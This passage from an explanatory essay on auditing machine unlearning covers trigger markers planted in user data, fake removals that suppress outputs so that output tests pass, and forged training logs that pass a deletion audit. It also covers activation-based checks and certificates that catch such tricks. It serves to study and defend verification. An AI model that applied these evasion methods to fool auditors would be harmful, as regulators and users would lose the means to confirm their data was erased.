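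The absence of a reaction is weaker evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SMS* that the marked records and the user's genuine ones are different data. If the developer retrains from scratch, it leaves out both, so a missing reaction is informative. But approximate unlearning removes the response to marked records much faster than it removes what the model learned from the genuine ones, which may remain after the trigger has stopped working completely.

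Wang and colleagues' remedy is to put the marker, which they call a seed, inside the genuine records without changing the records' labels. The developer trains the model both to do its normal task and to learn the whole record, including the seed. The user then trains a small program to recognise her seed in the model's outputs. This method ties the marker more closely to the genuine data and also works with approximate unlearning.

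The method requires the developer's cooperation during the original training, so it can't help with models that already exist. It also assumes that the developer trains honestly and might cheat only when asked to delete data. Few people would mark a chat in case they later want to delete it. Markers seem more practical for a newspaper or a hospital that supplies a large collection of data under contract.

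### Checks on outputs and internal activations

All output tests share a weakness, because the developer under audit controls the outputs. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, measured the effect of this weakness for image classifiers by building fake removals that left the model's internal processing of the pictures unchanged. For requests covering a whole category, such as every picture of one person, they adjusted only the final layer, which turns this processing into a label. For requests covering individual pictures, they left the model alone, intercepted those exact pictures and returned answers typical of pictures the model had never seen.

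Three output-based checks, including a membership test, accepted these fakes about 97 percent of the time, even though the fakes only suppress information and don't erase it. A developer that filtered a user's details out of a model's answers in good faith might also pass these checks while the details remained in the model.

Zhou and colleagues' own check compares the internal activations of the old and new models, meaning the numbers each computes while processing a picture. It measures four things:

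- which units respond most strongly to the picture
- how far its internal representation has moved
- whether the same other pictures are still its nearest neighbours
- whether it still fits in with pictures of its kind

The check makes the same measurements on pictures the developer was supposed to keep, because any update moves a model's activations somewhat. A removal passes only if at least two of the four changes are clearly larger for the deleted pictures than for the kept ones. The check was right in 98.9 percent of cases for whole categories and 94.9 percent for individual pictures, and more than 99 percent of the fakes failed it.

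The auditor needs both models, the deleted pictures, comparable retained pictures, and software that exposes the activations, but doesn't need the weights or the training logs. The auditor has to assume that the activations are genuine, and can't establish through this check that the audited model is the one customers use. A commercial developer could give this access to a regulator or a contracted auditor, but it is far more than an ordinary user gets.

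Passing the check shows that a real removal procedure ran, but not necessarily that it removed all the influence. Four of the six removal methods in the study were approximate. For the two accuracy figures, the researchers counted the check as correct when it accepted these methods' results, but they did not separately establish that the methods had removed everything. In one experiment, the researchers carried out only three quarters of the removal request, and the check still accepted the result 84 percent of the time for categories and 65 percent for individual pictures.

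The main tests for individual pictures also removed a tenth of the training data at once. The study did not cover language models, and one chat deleted from a language model's training set would probably leave a much fainter sign. The probe for outdated office-holders also reads activations, but it is meant to find facts that have probably changed, not the effect of a particular document.

### Why weights alone cannot prove erasure

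Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that auditors need more than full access to the weights, because different training data can lead to the same weights. When that happens, an auditor can't tell from the weights alone whether a particular record was used in training.

Their argument depends on how training works. At each step, the developer takes a batch of records, calculates for each one how the weights should change, and applies the average:

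$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla L(w_t, x_i)$$

Here w_t stands for the weights at step t, b for the number of records in the batch, η for the step size, and ∇L for the change computed from record x_i. The update averages these changes over the batch, so another batch that leaves out the disputed record may produce almost the same update. Such a match is easier to find with larger batches, because the averages of two large random batches are usually close.

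The same fact undermines training logs. A developer could offer a log that lists the batch used at every step and the resulting weights. An auditor would recompute some steps, confirm that the weights match within a small tolerance, and check that the deleted record never appears. But a dishonest developer could keep the old model, find substitutes for the batches that contained the record, and submit the altered log. Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the substitutes reproduced the original weights to within about one part in a million on the scale they used.

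Later work suggests that such forgeries are easier to catch than this implies. Recomputing a step on different hardware always introduces tiny errors, so auditors must allow some tolerance. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured those errors and found that the errors from existing forgeries were much larger, often by several orders of magnitude. An auditor who sets the tolerance no higher than the normal hardware error would reject these forgeries. Suliman and colleagues also suspect that constructing a perfect substitute from valid records may be computationally infeasible even for simple models. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds a proof that a randomly chosen record is extremely unlikely to work as a substitute, though this is less reassuring because a forger would not choose at random.

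These replies weaken the practical threat but don't refute the main point. If two users submitted identical text, swapping one copy for the other in the log produces no error. The formal definition of erasure supports the same conclusion, because it describes the models that a procedure would produce over many runs, while an auditor with one file of weights has the result of only one. Finding a user's address in a model's answers may be good evidence that erasure failed, but failing to find it, even with every weight available, does not prove that the developer left her data out.

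### Evidence of the process

Thudi and colleagues conclude that auditors have to verify what the developer did. The strongest arrangement would be for an auditor to watch the retraining, or for the retraining to run in a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't easily tamper with. Xue and colleagues describe a system of this kind for sharded training. Alternatively, the developer can produce a cryptographic proof that it carried out a computation correctly, which the auditor can check without seeing the data or repeating the work. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies such proofs to unlearning and includes defences against two published ways of forging a log. According to Xue and colleagues, both approaches require so much computation that they are hard to use at scale.

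Records managers have also long relied on evidence of the process. Nobody can inspect a shredded file, so agencies keep the destruction forms described earlier. A similar certificate for a model could identify the excluded records, the training run and the resulting weights, give the date, name the witness, and state what happened to the old model.

Neither a certificate that a file was shredded nor a certificate that a model's outdated training influence was removed can rule out a hidden copy. An office may have photocopied the file before shredding it, and a developer may have kept the old weights, missed a republished version of the text, or trained on answers that the old model wrote. But a file that really was shredded has no further effect, while a model stays in use, so if its certificate is wrong, the outdated influence keeps affecting the answers people get.

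The certificate also has to state which method was used. Retraining without a document erases its influence by definition, provided the list of copies was complete. After approximate unlearning, a certificate would confirm only that someone had run a program, and the results described earlier give little reason to assume that the influence is gone. Clarifai's certificate to the FTC covered only the data, so a regulator that also wants the models deleted should ask for a certificate that lists them.

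### Deleting data and keeping it for the check

Many of these checks require what a deletion request is supposed to remove. Membership tests require the deleted records, and Zhou and colleagues' method requires both those records and the old model. Baser and colleagues point out that the original model is typically unavailable after unlearning, particularly when the unlearning follows a GDPR request.

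The sample retention schedule has the same conflict, because the company deletes a stored chat after 30 days but can keep the models trained on it for twelve months. By the time the new model is ready, the company no longer has the chat to test it with.

One solution is to keep a cryptographic fingerprint of the chat, a short code calculated from its text that does not practically reveal the text. An auditor can compare this code with the codes of every document in the new training set. If none match, the exact chat is absent. However, changing a single character produces a different code, so a reformatted copy would go undetected. The auditor also can't use the code to question the model. For a fuller check, the user could keep her own copy of the chat and give it to the auditor. For a large group of deletions, an independent auditor could hold a random sample of the deleted chats under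 seal until the check is finished, then destroy it on a fixed date. The users in the sample should have to agree to this, since they asked for their chats to be deleted.

A developer that deletes the old model immediately can no longer compare the new model with it, but one that keeps it indefinitely still has a model with the expired influence. Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of its public models would allow later comparisons, but it would also keep the influence of every deleted chat in storage. For erasure, a reasonable compromise is to take the old model out of service, let only the auditor access it, and set a date for deleting it, subject to any legal hold.

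Outsiders can't count on the old model staying available through a commercial service. Ku and Siddiqui note that Claude Sonnet 3.7 left Anthropic's own service in February 2026 but stayed available on Google's for longer. An auditor planning a comparison should therefore record the old model's answers while it is still running, along with the exact prompts, settings and hosting service. Saved answers can't replace the model if a new question comes up later.

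Demotion avoids most of this difficulty. The superseded guideline remains in libraries and the former prime minister's term in the public record, so testers can keep using both while the model is in service. The conflict is sharpest for the deleted conversation, where the user has the strongest claim to erasure but is least able to check it herself.
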